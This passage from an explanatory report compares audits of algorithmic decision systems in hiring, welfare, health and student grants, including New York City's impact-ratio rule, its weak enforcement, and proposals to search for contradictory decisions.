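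If the tool gives scores, the selection rate is the share of the group that scores above the median. The ratio for the municipality's southern applicants is 0.33, the relative chance calculated earlier. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

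The calculation omits age and disability, and it allows auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. It also ignores qualifications, so a low ratio may have a lawful explanation and a perfect one can hide absurd decisions. For example, a tool that selects the 50 best of 100 men and the 50 worst of 100 women has an impact ratio of 1.

Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity. An employer is allowed to rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.5. If it selects 180 of 900 men and 180 of 900 women at the others, the combined rates are 20 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women, and every employer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

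For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider therefore can't tell whether it is breaking the law or falls outside it. The paper's title refers to this gap in the law.

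*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department in charge of enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. A candidate who never learns that a tool rejected her has no reason to complain. The city's helpline also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

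### Access compared with findings

| Audit | What the auditor had | How the finding emerged | Individual decisions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | records, scores, later health | comparison of groups at equal scores | in a simulation only |
| MiDAS | full case files | staff re-decided each case | yes, all those reviewed |
| Rotterdam | the model and its inputs | replay of altered profiles | profiles, not past decisions |
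| DUO | records plus totals by origin | comparison of groups | no |
| DWP advances | the operator's own records | comparison of groups | no |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | documents, law, complaints | legal and administrative review | individual complaints |
| New York City | records from employers or vendors | impact ratios | no |

Auditors could show from records that groups fared differently, but in most cases they first had to add data that the operator had not stored with the decisions. In the student grants audit, they added migration background. The DWP could test only the characteristics that claimants had reported. The health study already had data on race but also depended on data about later illness.

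Only the Rotterdam journalists needed access to the model, because only they set out to show what it did with each input. Their evidence of harm to particular people was the weakest, since they tested altered profiles rather than decisions about real people. Michigan's reviewers gathered the strongest evidence by reopening tens of thousands of files, which was the most laborious method.

None of the seven audits published a search for pairs of past decisions that contradict each other. The exchanges in the health study came closest, and the Dutch driving-licence experiment is still the clearest test of such a search on real administrative decisions. The New York law requires only rates, and the Dutch auditors had to use totals to work around the privacy rules. A search for pairs also requires someone to decide whether each feature counts for or against a favourable decision, and a regulator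 may prefer a ratio that needs no such judgement.

The Australian tool would be a good place to try this kind of audit. The department promises that people with similar characteristics and needs will receive the same funding, and an auditor could test that promise on the more than 200,000 assessments it holds. The software will probably pass, since a fixed formula gives identical answers to identical entries. Assessors may be less consistent, because they choose among 11 clinical instruments, each with its own margin of error, and two assessors could enter different answers for the same person. An auditor could measure this by asking several assessors to assess the same applicants, much as the insurance company did with its underwriters.

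In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) objects that most audits only check whether error rates are balanced between groups. A program that flags poor families for fraud at the same rate regardless of race can pass such a check, even though he considers mass surveillance of poor families wrong in itself. A search for contradictory decisions would not meet his objection either, because it takes the system's purpose for granted. The Dutch government reconsidered such a purpose when it repaid students without asking which of them had really lived at home.
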